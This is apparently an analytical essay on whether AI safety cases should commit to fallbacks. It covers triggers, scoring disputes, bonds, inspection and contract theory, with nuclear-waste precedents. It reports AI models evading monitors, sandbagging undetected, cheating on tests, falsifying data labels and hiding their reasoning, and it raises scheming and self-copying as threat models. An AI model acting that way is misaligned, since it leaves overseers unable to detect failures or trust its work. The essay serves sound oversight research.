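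By September 2026, failures had become harder to detect, at least at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than Sol. Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information, and Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could sandbag undetected, and on some sabotage tasks it sometimes escaped the company's internal monitors.

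Those instructions were artificial, and OpenAI says Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. Monitors that could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning were much better at detecting sabotage. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide the reasoning for a difficult task inside unrelated text, so misconduct that requires long reasoning should remain easier to catch. But the decline also appeared in tests that did not ask the model to hide anything.

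It is unclear why monitorability fell. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says some safety researchers were alarmed by reports that part of Astra's reasoning is not in natural language. OpenAI's chief scientist and several colleagues criticised the original report for causing undue alarm. In the system card, OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. The company is still investigating the cause, so it cannot yet promise that a particular repair would work.

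OpenAI has promised that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it has new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit. OpenAI already scores its monitors on a fixed set of tests, so it could turn this commitment into a proper trigger by naming a minimum score and the action it would take if the monitors fell below it.

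Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR (2026) found somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more serious tendencies. In June 2026 METR warned that it could become more concerned if Sol's successors misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection. Astra had fewer serious flags, greater evaluation awareness and less informative reasoning. One would expect these results from a model that conceals more, but a better-aligned model whose reasoning had become shorter for unrelated reasons could also produce them.

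### Ten known failures

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), from Anthropic, report a more favourable result in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents to repair ten common faults, including deception, compliance with jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each fault, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small open model and built on one another's results for up to 48 hours.

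The agents worked to improve a score based on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. For each benchmark, the score measures how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new method closes:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. If a method closes 60 percent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 40 percent but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore could not succeed by improving the model only on the easy benchmarks.

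The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the gains carried over to a benchmark the agents never saw and to models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the faults, Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas and the agents' result is the best of about 150 attempts.

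In a separate trial, an agent worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72 percent. If an audit revealed one of these known faults, a developer might have a promising repair within days, so a fallback commitment could reasonably set a short deadline for the repair.

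Agents that do the repairs can cheat too. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to get a lucky score. None of these cases produced a method that the study reports, but the agents were not trying hard to evade detection.

Success on these ten faults is weak evidence that the method will work on faults nobody has identified. The researchers chose the ten partly because good tests for them already existed, and such faults are likely to be easier to repair. Even if the ten had been a random sample of all possible faults, ten successes would show with 95 percent confidence only that the method works on at least 74 percent of all possible faults.

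Without a test for a fault, the agents also have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues point out that repairing one fault can make another worse, so in the trial on Claude they rejected any method that significantly worsened any of the ten listed faults. A method that worsened an unlisted fault could still have passed. They also found that the results did not generalise when the agents worked to improve the score on only one benchmark for a fault. If a single benchmark is too narrow even for the fault it measures, it is poor evidence about a different fault.

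Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the next generation's faults from those of earlier generations. This might extend the list of known faults, but it would work best if new faults resembled the old ones. They did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training. In the OpenAI and Apollo experiment, additional capability training raised o4-mini's rate of covert actions from 0.3 to 0.8 percent, still well below the original 8.7 percent.

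### One model, three time horizons

Even when researchers agree on a test, the result can depend on how they score it. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies the task did not allow. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

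Suppose a developer's monitoring has been shown to work only for models with a time horizon of up to 40 hours, and the developer has promised to suspend any model above that. The trigger would give these results for Sol:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval | Suspend the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
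| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Yes |

Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task honestly. Counting it as success treats an exploit as proof of skill at the task. When METR discarded attempts that involved cheating, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that matter most. A developer that wanted to keep its model running could in good faith defend counting cheating as failure, and a worried regulator could defend counting it as success.

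The outcome also depends on who bears the burden of proof. If the regulator had to show with 95 percent confidence that the horizon exceeded 40 hours, an estimate of 71 hours would not be enough, because its interval starts at 13. If the developer had to show that the horizon was below 40 hours, even the standard method would leave no margin, because its interval extends to exactly 40.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. That is a sensible way to reach a judgment, but a developer and a regulator could weigh the same evidence differently.

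A written commitment could avoid much of this dispute by specifying the scoring method before the test. It should also require a separate count of cheating, since cheating is itself evidence that alignment training has fallen short. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. If the commitment set a limit on cheating, the developer might have to act even when nobody could agree on the time horizon. METR notes that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect the cheating rate, so the commitment would have to specify those too.

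### Failures that a trigger can detect

Outsiders can currently verify a failure if it leaves a record that the model cannot alter, as an intrusion into another company's server does, or if a test has correct answers that both sides accept. For example, Apollo counted false data labels in a simulated research task and found that Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. These counts prove misconduct in the test, but they may not show how often the models would falsify labels in real use.

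Auditors can usually only suspect sandbagging or hidden goals. They may notice uneven performance or a strange pattern in a model's internal activity, but the UK study shows how easily they can suspect the wrong models. Those signs could justify a closer investigation or a temporary restriction, but they would be weak grounds for a large penalty, even if an auditor had the legal power to seek one.

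Some failures may leave no sign. For example, a model that recognises audits and can mislead without writing out much reasoning might give slightly poor research advice. The experiments cannot show how common such failures are, because in each one the researchers knew beforehand what flaw or behaviour they were looking for.

Losing a means of detection is easier to measure. A developer can check whether its monitors still catch planted sabotage, or how often a model recognises a named set of tests, without knowing whether the model has misbehaved in real use. If worse results on these checks triggered the fallback, it would take effect when the evidence for the safety case weakened. It would sometimes restrict a safe model. Astra might be an example, since its monitorability fell but it broke fewer rules than its predecessor.

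## Arguments: whether a safety case should commit to a fallback in advance

A developer that doesn't commit to a fallback in advance can judge each problem as it arises, with more information than it had at approval, and could avoid restricting a safe model. A commitment is worth making only if that later judgment is likely to be worse than a rule written early.

### What a commitment adds

Before approval, the developer has no customers for the new model and does not know whether the technique will fail, so it can choose a sensible response while it has little to lose. After release, stopping means losing revenue and publicly admitting an error, and the people deciding whether to stop are often those who would be blamed. Even honest staff may then ask for more evidence than they would have before. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, observes that companies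 resist written triggers because triggers limit managers' freedom, while vagueness preserves bargaining power with regulators and competitors. If so, managers presumably expect triggers to have some effect.

A written fallback also shows reviewers how much of the safety case depends on the unproven technique. If the fallback in the debate example is to switch off the agent copy, a reviewer can infer that nothing else in the safety case makes the agent safe enough to run. If the developer promised only to add monitoring, the reviewer could ask for evidence that monitoring would be enough without debate training.

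Company frameworks have often left their fallback plans unclear. Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five frameworks, dating from late 2023 to early 2025, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The essay appeared in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute series, but the authors write for themselves. They found that no company stated how much risk it would accept after applying its safeguards, or how it would estimate that risk. The frameworks also left out cases in which a safeguard fails without anyone noticing. Google DeepMind planned to monitor its models' reasoning, and Collman and colleagues asked what the company would do after a warning and how quickly.

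A complete fallback answers those two questions but not their main criticism, that the companies treated a list of foreseen dangers as complete and a reassuring test result as proof that a model lacked a capability. They want developers to publish estimates of the total risk and of each safeguard's reliability. Some of their criticism is out of date, since OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines call for an independent risk estimate and a written dissent. But without an estimate of how likely the technique is to fail, reviewers still have to guess how often the fallback will be needed.

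Mengesha's main argument is that advance commitments would help organizations coordinate. If a serious failure happened today, developers, cloud providers and regulators would not know how the others intended to respond. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which each of them files the events that would make it act, the action it would take and the resources it has set aside. Filers could also post bonds, which they would lose if one of those events occurred and they did not act. A cloud provider that knew a developer would suspend a model within 48 hours could prepare for the interruption, and a competitor could promise to suspend similar models at the same time.

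In support, Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation, in which people invested far less in avoiding a disaster when they did not know where the danger threshold lay. A registry would reduce uncertainty about what others will do, though not about where the threshold for AI lies. Mengesha also thinks disclosure without legal force may be enough to improve coordination substantially. This argument therefore supports publishing a fallback more strongly than it supports making one binding.

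### When the technique and the fallback fail together

A fallback reduces risk only if it works when the technique has failed. If *p* is the probability that the technique fails, and *q* is the probability that the fallback also fails in that case, the probability that both fail is *p* × *q*.

If the technique fails with probability 0.3 and the fallback fails independently with probability 0.1, both fail 3 percent of the time. But a model that conceals its aims may defeat both the technique and the audits that are supposed to trigger the fallback. If this raises the probability that the fallback fails when the technique does to 0.5, both fail 15 percent of the time, and a safety case that assumed independence would understate the risk by a factor of five.

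Drills can miss this difference. A developer that rehearses a shutdown with a well-behaved model measures how often the fallback fails while the technique is working. The fallback might fail in 10 percent of drills but 50 percent of the time when the technique has failed. A better drill would use a model that researchers had trained to misbehave, as in the auditing games.

The estimate of *q* must also include failures that nobody notices. If audits detect 70 percent of failures and the shutdown works in 90 percent of the cases they detect, the fallback succeeds only 63 percent of the time. *q* is then 0.37, and the probability that both the technique and the fallback fail is about 11 percent.

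A developer can lower *q* by choosing a fallback that does not share the technique's weaknesses. Cutting the power to an isolated data centre, for example, works whether or not the model is honest.

### Approving what reviewers would otherwise refuse

Critics of fallbacks can argue that a promise of later action makes reviewers too lenient. Suppose reviewers accept at most a 5 percent chance of a failure with no working protection. They would reject a technique that fails 30 percent of the time if it had no fallback. If the developer adds a fallback that reviewers believe fails independently 10 percent of the time, they calculate a 3 percent risk and approve. But if *q*, the chance that the fallback fails when the technique has failed, is really 0.5, they have accepted a 15 percent risk, three times their limit. EPA's approval of the Los Angeles plan also relied on a promise of later measures.

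Reviewers can respond by giving the fallback less credit. If they assume that *q* is 0.5 unless the developer shows otherwise, they will approve only techniques with a failure probability of 10 percent or less. They could also leave the fallback out of the calculation, so that it could only add safety. That would fully answer the objection, but truly unproven techniques would never pass, and any that did pass would hardly need a fallback.

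### Triggers that go out of date

A trigger that suits the current model may be useless for the next one. For example, a developer might promise to pause if a model's written reasoning mentions sabotage more than a certain number of times. That count would fall when models put less incriminating information into their reasoning, as Astra has, even if the models had not improved. Mengesha points out that false alarms from a badly set trigger create pressure to relax the standard, while missed failures let harm build up.

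This is a good reason to revise triggers, but not to leave them out. A commitment could expire after six months, with the system returning to its restricted form unless reviewers have approved a new trigger by then. The developer could tighten a trigger alone but would need the reviewers' consent to loosen it. It could not loosen a trigger while someone was disputing whether it had been met. A slow reviewer would then delay the developer, whereas EPA's slowness in Los Angeles delayed only the fallback.

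### A developer that stops alone

A developer that keeps its promise may lose ground to less careful ones, which is the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause pledge. Some AI safety researchers go further and argue that a company clearly more responsible than its competitors often should not pause, because it can use its models to reduce the dangers the others create.

This view rests on a pessimistic estimate of what developers will be able to prove. A "high-assurance" safety case would have to show that the chance of an existential catastrophe is very low, for example 0.25 percent. For a system that outperforms the best human experts, the developer would have to show that even the most capable governments could not steal the model, and rule out scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while pursuing others.

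Suppose unusually favourable evidence reduced the chance of scheming to 3 percent. To bring the risk of a catastrophe from scheming down to 0.25 percent, the developer would still have to show that its other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe in at least 11 out of 12 cases where the model was scheming. These researchers think companies are unlikely to manage this within a few years and will carry on anyway, because they would lose their place at the frontier if they paused for many years.

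If that is right, a company that voluntarily promises to wait for proof will probably break its promise, and only a rule that binds all the leading developers would make them wait. A fallback is less demanding, since the developer can proceed as long as the technique seems to work. But a developer would face the same competitive pressure if its fallback required it to switch off its best model for much longer than the pauses of 2026.

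The objection is weaker if the fallback restricts a model instead of stopping it. A developer that limits its model to work that staff can check keeps some of the benefit and can continue its safety research. A developer can also set money aside for a pause. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford one, but Collman and colleagues note that it had removed this passage by March 2025. None of the other frameworks they reviewed contained such a promise. A company with a year's money in reserve could still lose its lead by stopping, but it could keep its promise without going bankrupt.

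### Plans that exist only on paper

Mengesha warns of "performative compliance", in which organizations file detailed plans that they have neither the capacity nor the intention to carry out, and others may then believe the problem is under control. The sociologist Lee Clarke called such plans "fantasy documents" in his 1999 book *Mission Improbable*. BP had a government-approved response plan for oil spills in the Gulf of Mexico before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, in which oil flowed into the Gulf for 87 days. The plan listed walruses among the local wildlife, although none live there.

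A fallback can also fail because of an ordinary technical fault, as OpenAI's automatic stop did in September 2026. Mengesha suggests regular tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario. Such exercises can show that two teams each expect the other to act, but they would probably not reveal a faulty stop mechanism.

Reviewers could therefore require a live test before approval. They would send an unannounced false alert, time the response, and check whether the model had stopped and whether staff could still do essential work without it. They should repeat the test whenever the developer changes the systems involved. Reviewers should give the planned fallback no credit in the risk calculation until the developer passes.

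### Harm that cannot be undone

Even a fallback that works perfectly does nothing about harm that happened before the trigger. If *H* is the loss when both the technique and the fallback fail, and *L* is the smaller loss that occurs before a successful fallback takes effect, the expected loss is

*p* × [*q* × *H* + (1 − *q*) × *L*]

If *p* is 0.3, *H* is 100 units and *L* is 10 units, the expected loss is 5.7 units when *q* is 0.1 and 16.5 units when *q* is 0.5. If the first failure does all the damage, for instance because the model copies itself to computers the developer does not control, then *L* equals *H* and the expected loss is 30 units however good the fallback is.

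Collman and colleagues consider this the usual situation for the most advanced AI. They argue that other industries could learn from their disasters because the damage was limited, whereas the worst outcome of frontier AI research is human extinction. Many readers will think extinction less likely than they do, but the arithmetic also applies to lesser harms that happen all at once. A developer can partly address this by triggering the fallback earlier, for example when monitors become less reliable. If there may be no warning, the developer needs a restriction already in place when the failure occurs.

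### Refusal until proof: California's nuclear law

A regulator could avoid these difficulties by refusing approval until the developer proves that the technique works. California adopted such a rule for nuclear power in 1976. Reactors produce spent fuel that stays radioactive for thousands of years, and the United States had no permanent way to dispose of it. The law bars new nuclear plants until the state's Energy Commission finds that a "demonstrated technology or means" of disposal exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. The legislature can overrule such a finding. *Section 25524.2*, as published by LegalFix, exempts named reactors at Diablo Canyon and San Onofre.

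California justified the law on economic grounds. If utilities had nowhere to send spent fuel, their storage pools could fill up, and they might face unpredictable costs or have to shut reactors down. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, so the law's survival depended on this economic justification, which the U.S. Supreme Court accepted in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983).

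The rule has done what its text required, without anyone having to prove that the search for a disposal method had failed. Ryan (1978), in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition Relating to Nuclear Reprocessing*, reported to the federal regulator that the Energy Commission had denied three utilities' request to reconsider its negative finding on disposal in March 1978. The rule's condition was still unmet in September 2026, according to Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*.

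The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took the opposite course. In 1977 it decided to keep licensing reactors without a disposal method, because it saw progress toward one and operators could store the fuel in the meantime. It later based licensing on a formal prediction that permanent disposal would be available "when necessary". In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the latest version of this prediction because the NRC had not calculated the environmental effects of never finding a permanent site, which the court called "a possibility that cannot be ignored", as quoted in Legal Newsline's *D.C. Circuit sides with state AGs over nuclear storage rule*. According to the NRC's *Waste Confidence*, the agency then halted all licensing that relied on the prediction.

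On-site storage had meanwhile become the fallback, although nobody had designed it as one. The D.C. Circuit (2012) noted that plants had used "temporary" storage for decades longer than anticipated and had packed the fuel more densely. The court required the NRC to examine what would happen if disposal failed, but did not require it to commit to a response. After the NRC revised its analysis, the same court accepted its assumptions as reasonable, according to the case summary in Midpage's *New York v. U.S.* In that ruling, the D.C. Circuit (2016) observed that the country still had no permanent solution. A safety case could likewise describe the consequences of failure in detail but leave the developer free to do nothing about them.

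It is hard to estimate how much California lost by refusing new nuclear plants. When utilities challenged the law, a federal trial court found that they would revive their plans for new plants if they won, so the law was discouraging construction then. The law may matter less now. In Insurance Journal's *California Is Reconsidering Nuclear Energy After 50-Year Ban* (2026), Ralph Cavanagh, who helped negotiate an agreement to close Diablo Canyon, says that no utility in the state has had "the slightest interest" in a technology so costly and inflexible. Still, Diablo Canyon produced more than 8 percent of California's electricity in 2025, so the state may have given up a considerable amount of low-carbon power.

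Refusal has also come under political pressure. A bill introduced in California in 2026 would have exempted reactor designs with a recent federal licence. Its sponsor argued that the state had made its choice for the needs of another era. Opponents answered that the country was "hardly any closer" to responsible disposal than in 1976 (Davis Vanguard, *Environmental Groups Celebrate Defeat of AB 2647*, 2026). Legislators reduced the bill to a study of new nuclear plants, and the governor signed it in September (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry*, 2026).

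New Jersey went further and repealed its own 40-year-old version of the rule that year. Its governor called it "an outdated standard that cannot be met", according to WHYY's *New Jersey lifts de-facto moratorium on new nuclear facilities*. The rule ended without the proof it had required. But repealing it took a public vote of the legislature, whereas a company can usually abandon a voluntary fallback by changing its own policy.

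California's utilities could not meet the condition themselves, because it depended on the federal government. An AI developer could do the research needed to prove its technique, so refusal would give it a strong reason to try. But this helps only if proof is possible, and nobody yet knows how to produce the exploration guarantee for debate training. A rule that demanded that guarantee could last as long as California's rule.

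### When commitment is the better choice

Commitment is better than discretion if three conditions hold:

- The people who would decide later have much to lose by stopping.
- The developer can describe a warning sign in advance that outsiders can check.
- An unnecessary stop costs little compared with a missed failure.

Discretion is better than an advance commitment if nobody can foresee what a failure will look like, or if an independent body with good information and the power to act will make the decision. A developer can also combine the two by committing to an immediate restriction when the trigger occurs and leaving the repair to later judgment, since it cannot know the right repair before it knows the fault. Reviewers would have to approve the repair before the restriction ends, because otherwise the developer could lift the restriction as soon as it became expensive. The commitment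 must also cover how often the developer tests, or the developer could avoid the trigger by not looking for failures.

Committing to a fallback is better than refusing approval only under stricter conditions. The benefit of using the system early must exceed the expected loss. With the numbers above, a benefit worth 10 units would justify approval if *q* were 0.1 but not if it were 0.5. Reviewers therefore need evidence that the fallback will work when the technique has failed. The developer must have the fallback ready and tested at approval, and an outside body must be able to compel its use. Any harm done before the fallback is triggered must also be small or reversible. If any of these conditions is not met, reviewers should refuse approval or limit it to uses that are safe without the technique.

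In the debate example, reviewers could approve the restricted oracle immediately, because staff can check its answers. They should refuse the agent as long as its false results could shape the next model before an audit caught them. If the developer quarantined the agent's results until someone had checked them, a failure would do less harm before triggering the fallback, and the fallback might then be enough to justify running the agent.

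## Formal models: enforcing a fallback when failure cannot be proved

An outside body can compel a fallback only if it can establish that the trigger has occurred. In the debate example, the developer's researchers might be certain that training has failed but have no evidence that would convince a court. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly in contracts between buyers and sellers.

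### What a court can observe

*Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (Moore and Hart, 1988) points out that parties to a contract often cannot describe future events in enough detail for an outsider to verify later which one occurred. An earlier version of the article (Hart and Moore, 1985) models a buyer and a seller who both learn what a good is worth and what it costs to supply, while a court can observe neither. The court can see how much the buyer paid, which messages the two sides exchanged and whether the sale took place, but not which side refused if it fell through. The contract can therefore set only two prices, one for a sale and one for no sale, unless it makes them depend on the messages.

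A fallback that begins "if debate training fails" has the same defect, because the developer can deny the failure and the regulator cannot prove it. The regulator can see whether the agent copy is running, whether a report has arrived and whether money is on deposit, so it can attach a penalty to any of these.

Hart and Moore also assume that the two parties can agree at any time to replace their contract with a new one. California and EPA did something similar when they replaced an enforceable commitment with letters of intent. A fallback meant to protect the public is safer if the developer and the regulator cannot waive it between themselves.

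Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, call the power to decide what happens when a contract doesn't cover a situation "residual rights of control", and assign it to whoever owns the asset. If a publisher orders a print run and the contract doesn't mention a second one, the owner of the printing press decides whether to do it. Likewise, an AI developer owns its model, so it decides everything its fallback commitment doesn't specify.

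A law could transfer part of that power, such as by letting an outside body refuse to renew the agent's permit without proving fault. Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* compares control rights to any other good, which some owners may use more efficiently than others. The drawback of the transfer is that people invest less in an asset when someone else can later demand a share of the gains. A regulator that could stop any model without giving a reason might discourage the research that would make the technique work.

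### How much a weak test can show

Suppose debate training has a 0.3 probability of failing, and a test passes 95 percent of techniques that work and 60 percent of those that have failed, an error rate within the range of the auditing games. Of 100 such techniques, 70 work, and 66.5 of these pass. The other 30 have failed, and 18 of these pass. A technique that passes therefore has a 21 percent chance of having failed (18 out of 84.5).

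The same calculation works with odds:

odds of failure after a pass = odds before × (pass rate of failed techniques / pass rate of working techniques)

The odds of failure start at 3 to 7, and passing the test multiplies them by 0.60/0.95, or about 0.63. To reduce the chance of failure to 5 percent, the odds must fall to 1 to 19. A test that still passed 95 percent of working techniques could then pass at most about 12 percent of failed ones.

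Repeating the weak test could also achieve this. Five passes in a row would reduce the chance of failure to about 4 percent only if the tests were independent, and tests that use the same method tend to miss the same flaws. Requiring five passes would also reject 23 percent of working techniques.

If the developer must take the test once and everyone acts on the result, the agent runs after a pass and stays off after a fail, whichever kind of fallback the safety case contains. The kind of fallback matters when there is no test, or when a pass is not convincing enough. The table assumes that restricting a working technique costs $1 billion, that unrestricted use of a failed technique causes $10 billion in harm, and that the restriction prevents all of it. The table leaves out the cost of testing.

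| Rule | Failed techniques in unrestricted use, per 100 | Working techniques restricted, per 100 | Expected cost per technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure-triggered, no test | 30 | 0 | $3.00 billion |
| Either kind, agent runs after one pass | 18 | 3.5 | $1.84 billion |
| Success-released, 5 percent standard, one test | 0 | 70 | $0.70 billion |
| Success-released, 5 percent standard, five independent tests | 2.3 | 15.8 | $0.39 billion |

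In the third row the fallback never ends, because a single pass cannot meet the standard. This wastes every technique that works, but it costs less than running the agent after one pass. Permanent restriction is cheaper only if a failure costs at least 3.7 times as much as a needless restriction. If a failure cost $2 billion, for example, relying on one pass would cost $0.40 billion, while permanent restriction would still cost $0.70 billion.

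### The reward for not testing

The developer faces different costs. Suppose the unrestricted agent earns it $1 billion whether or not debate training works. Under a failure-triggered fallback, testing gives it a 15.5 percent chance of losing that income, an expected loss of $155 million. Testing also cuts the chance of an undetected failure by 12 percentage points, which prevents an expected $1.2 billion of harm. But if the developer would have to pay for less than about 13 percent of that harm, it does better financially by not testing.

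Forcing the developer to publish its results can make this worse. Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, find that firms learn more about their products' risks when they may withhold bad news. Mandatory disclosure is better for consumers once the firm has the information, but it gives the firm a reason not to look for it. Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, similarly conclude that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary, but may not if it is mandatory. A law that requires developers to report safeguard failures should therefore also require them to look for such failures.

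Private testing can benefit the regulator. Herresthal, an economist at the University of Bonn, models a decision maker with a higher safety standard than the agent who tests the product. The agent can exploit secret testing only if the decision maker is already inclined to keep the product, a situation similar to a failure-triggered fallback. In that case, secrecy hurts the decision maker if the two disagree slightly about safety, but benefits both if they disagree a lot. A ban on private tests could therefore leave the regulator worse off when a developer's safety standard is far below its own.

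### Reversing the burden of proof

A success-released fallback changes the developer's incentive, because the agent stays off without evidence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives a further reason to expect disclosure when people treat silence as a bad sign. In its example, a seller has closed boxes that hold up to 100 apples, and may be vague about the number but may not lie. If the label promises "at least six" apples, buyers conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If there is no label, they assume the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number.

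*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) obtains the same result for a salesman or a regulated firm that chooses which facts to report. The decision maker adopts "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is very unfavourable. The result holds only if reporting costs nothing and the decision maker can detect withholding.

AI regulators often could not tell when a developer was withholding a failed test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that inferring bad news from silence breaks down when the audience doesn't know how much the speaker knows. Suppose half of all developers have taken the test in the example, and those that failed it say nothing. A regulator cannot distinguish them from developers that never tested. The chance that a silent developer's technique has failed is then 36 percent, compared with 77 percent if the regulator knew that every developer had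 tested. A success-released fallback doesn't depend on this inference, since the restriction remains whatever the reason for the silence.

It does make the developer eager to pass, and the developer often designs the test. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) describe a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant who has a 30 percent chance of being guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that implicates every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60 percent of defendants, and half of those convicted are innocent.

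A developer facing a 5 percent standard would similarly want a test that techniques that have failed still pass as often as the standard allows, and would have no reason to pay for a better one. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019) find in *Test Design and Minimum Standards* that sellers who choose the test tend toward simple pass/fail certification, and that a social planner could improve matters by raising the standard.

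The developer could also repeat a test and report only the best result. With three independent attempts at the weak test, a failed technique would have a 94 percent chance of passing at least once. To prevent this, the developer should have to register each attempt before it starts.

### Paying for inspection

Continuous outside testing would be expensive, but occasional inspections can also deter concealment. If an inspector applies the weak test in a randomly chosen half of all quarters, the inspector has a 20 percent chance of detecting a failed technique in any one quarter. If the results are independent, the chance over a year is 59 percent. The dates must be unpredictable, or the developer could prepare for them.

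Successful deterrence weakens the inspector's incentive to inspect. If developers behave well because they expect inspections, inspectors will find little and may inspect less to save money, which would give developers less reason to behave well. A law can avoid this by fixing the average frequency of inspections and funding them in advance. It should also attach an automatic consequence to a bad result, because bank examiners often found problems and then did little.

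Competitors can do some of the inspecting. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, study firms that test rivals' products, hoping to get them blocked from sale. They find that testing by a regulator crowds out this testing and can reduce firms' efforts to comply. The regulator can instead rely on competitors and test only to verify their evidence, which works in industries with a moderate number of firms that each have a strong brand and high quality. Frontier AI developers fit that description fairly well and could test one another's public models. They could not test an agent running in a rival's offline data centre, so the debate example still needs an inspector with access to the data centre.

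### Dates and deliverables

A contract can replace an unverifiable event with a related one that anyone can check. Grossman gives the example of a car. Its quality of construction is hard to describe or prove, but a breakdown is easy to verify, so a warranty against breakdowns can stand in for a guarantee of quality. The substitute works only if badly built cars break down more often than well-built ones.

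For an AI safety case, the substitute could be a count of planted errors that a monitor catches, or a date by which the developer must file certain results. A missed date is easy to prove, but the commitment also has to define what counts as a filing. California met the Clean Air Act's three-year filing deadline with a plan that contained no contingency measures. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has a clear time limit, but staff still have to judge whether an alert is false.

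Once a measure has consequences, the developer will try to score better on it, sometimes without improving safety. If auditors planted the same kinds of error every quarter, the developer could train its monitor to recognise only those. Auditors should therefore write new errors for each test, and the developer should not see them beforehand.

### Bonds and liability

A bond deters concealment if the developer expects to lose at least as much as it would gain:

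probability of detection × bond ≥ gain from concealment

If hiding a failure is worth $2 billion and the probability of detection is 0.4, the bond must be at least $5 billion. At a probability of 0.2, it would have to be $10 billion.

A failed test should lead only to the restriction, and the developer should forfeit the bond only if it hides the result or keeps the agent running. The weak test rejects 5 percent of working techniques, so if failure alone forfeited the bond, each test would cost an honest developer with a working technique an expected $250 million, giving it another reason not to test.

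Fines and lawsuits can take no more than a company has. A developer with assets of $3 billion and a 40% chance of detection faces an expected loss of at most $1.2 billion, which will not deter it from a gain of $2 billion. The chance of detection would have to rise to two-thirds to deter it. The same company could pay for at most $3 billion of the damage from a $10 billion disaster, even if a court clearly held it liable.

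A deposit made before deployment at least guarantees that the money exists, but it also ties the money up. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a $5 billion bond costs the developer $250 million a year, which may exclude smaller companies. Those companies could instead buy a guarantee from an insurer, which would then have its own reason to inspect them.

The lost interest can act as a penalty for delay. In *Renegotiation Design With Unverifiable Information*, Aghion, Dewatripont and Rey (1994) consider using financial "hostages", which a party gets back without interest, in this way. They find that contracts can typically achieve efficient investment despite unverifiable information if they control later renegotiation, partly by specifying what happens when talks break down.

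In the AI example, the penalty for delay would not be enough by itself to deter it. The developer would lose about $685,000 a day in interest while it disputed a trigger, but an agent earning $2 billion a year would bring in about $5.5 million a day. The agent therefore has to stay off during the dispute. Makena's maker, by contrast, could sell its drug until the proceedings ended.

### Making the parties report truthfully

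Two parties who both know a fact may be able to reveal it to a court that cannot check it. Moore and Repullo designed a mechanism for this in 1988. *Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) illustrates it with a good that is worth either 14 or 10 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing. Both sides know the value, and the buyer is supposed to pay it.

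1. The buyer states the value. If the buyer says 14, the price is 14 and the process ends.
2. If the buyer says 10, the seller can accept 10 or challenge the statement.
3. After a challenge, the buyer pays a fine of 9 to a third party and may then buy the good for 6.
4. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the 6 and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the third party keeps the fine, the seller pays another 9, and a coin toss decides who gets the good.

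If the good is worth 14, a buyer who has lied gains 8 by accepting the offer and an average of 7 from the coin toss, so the buyer accepts. The seller then collects 15 instead of 10, and so has good reason to challenge. The buyer loses 1 by lying but would have broken even by telling the truth. If the good is worth 10, the buyer gains only 4 by accepting and an average of 5 from the coin toss, so the buyer refuses. The seller then loses 4 by making an unjustified challenge instead of earning 10, so the seller also does best by being honest.

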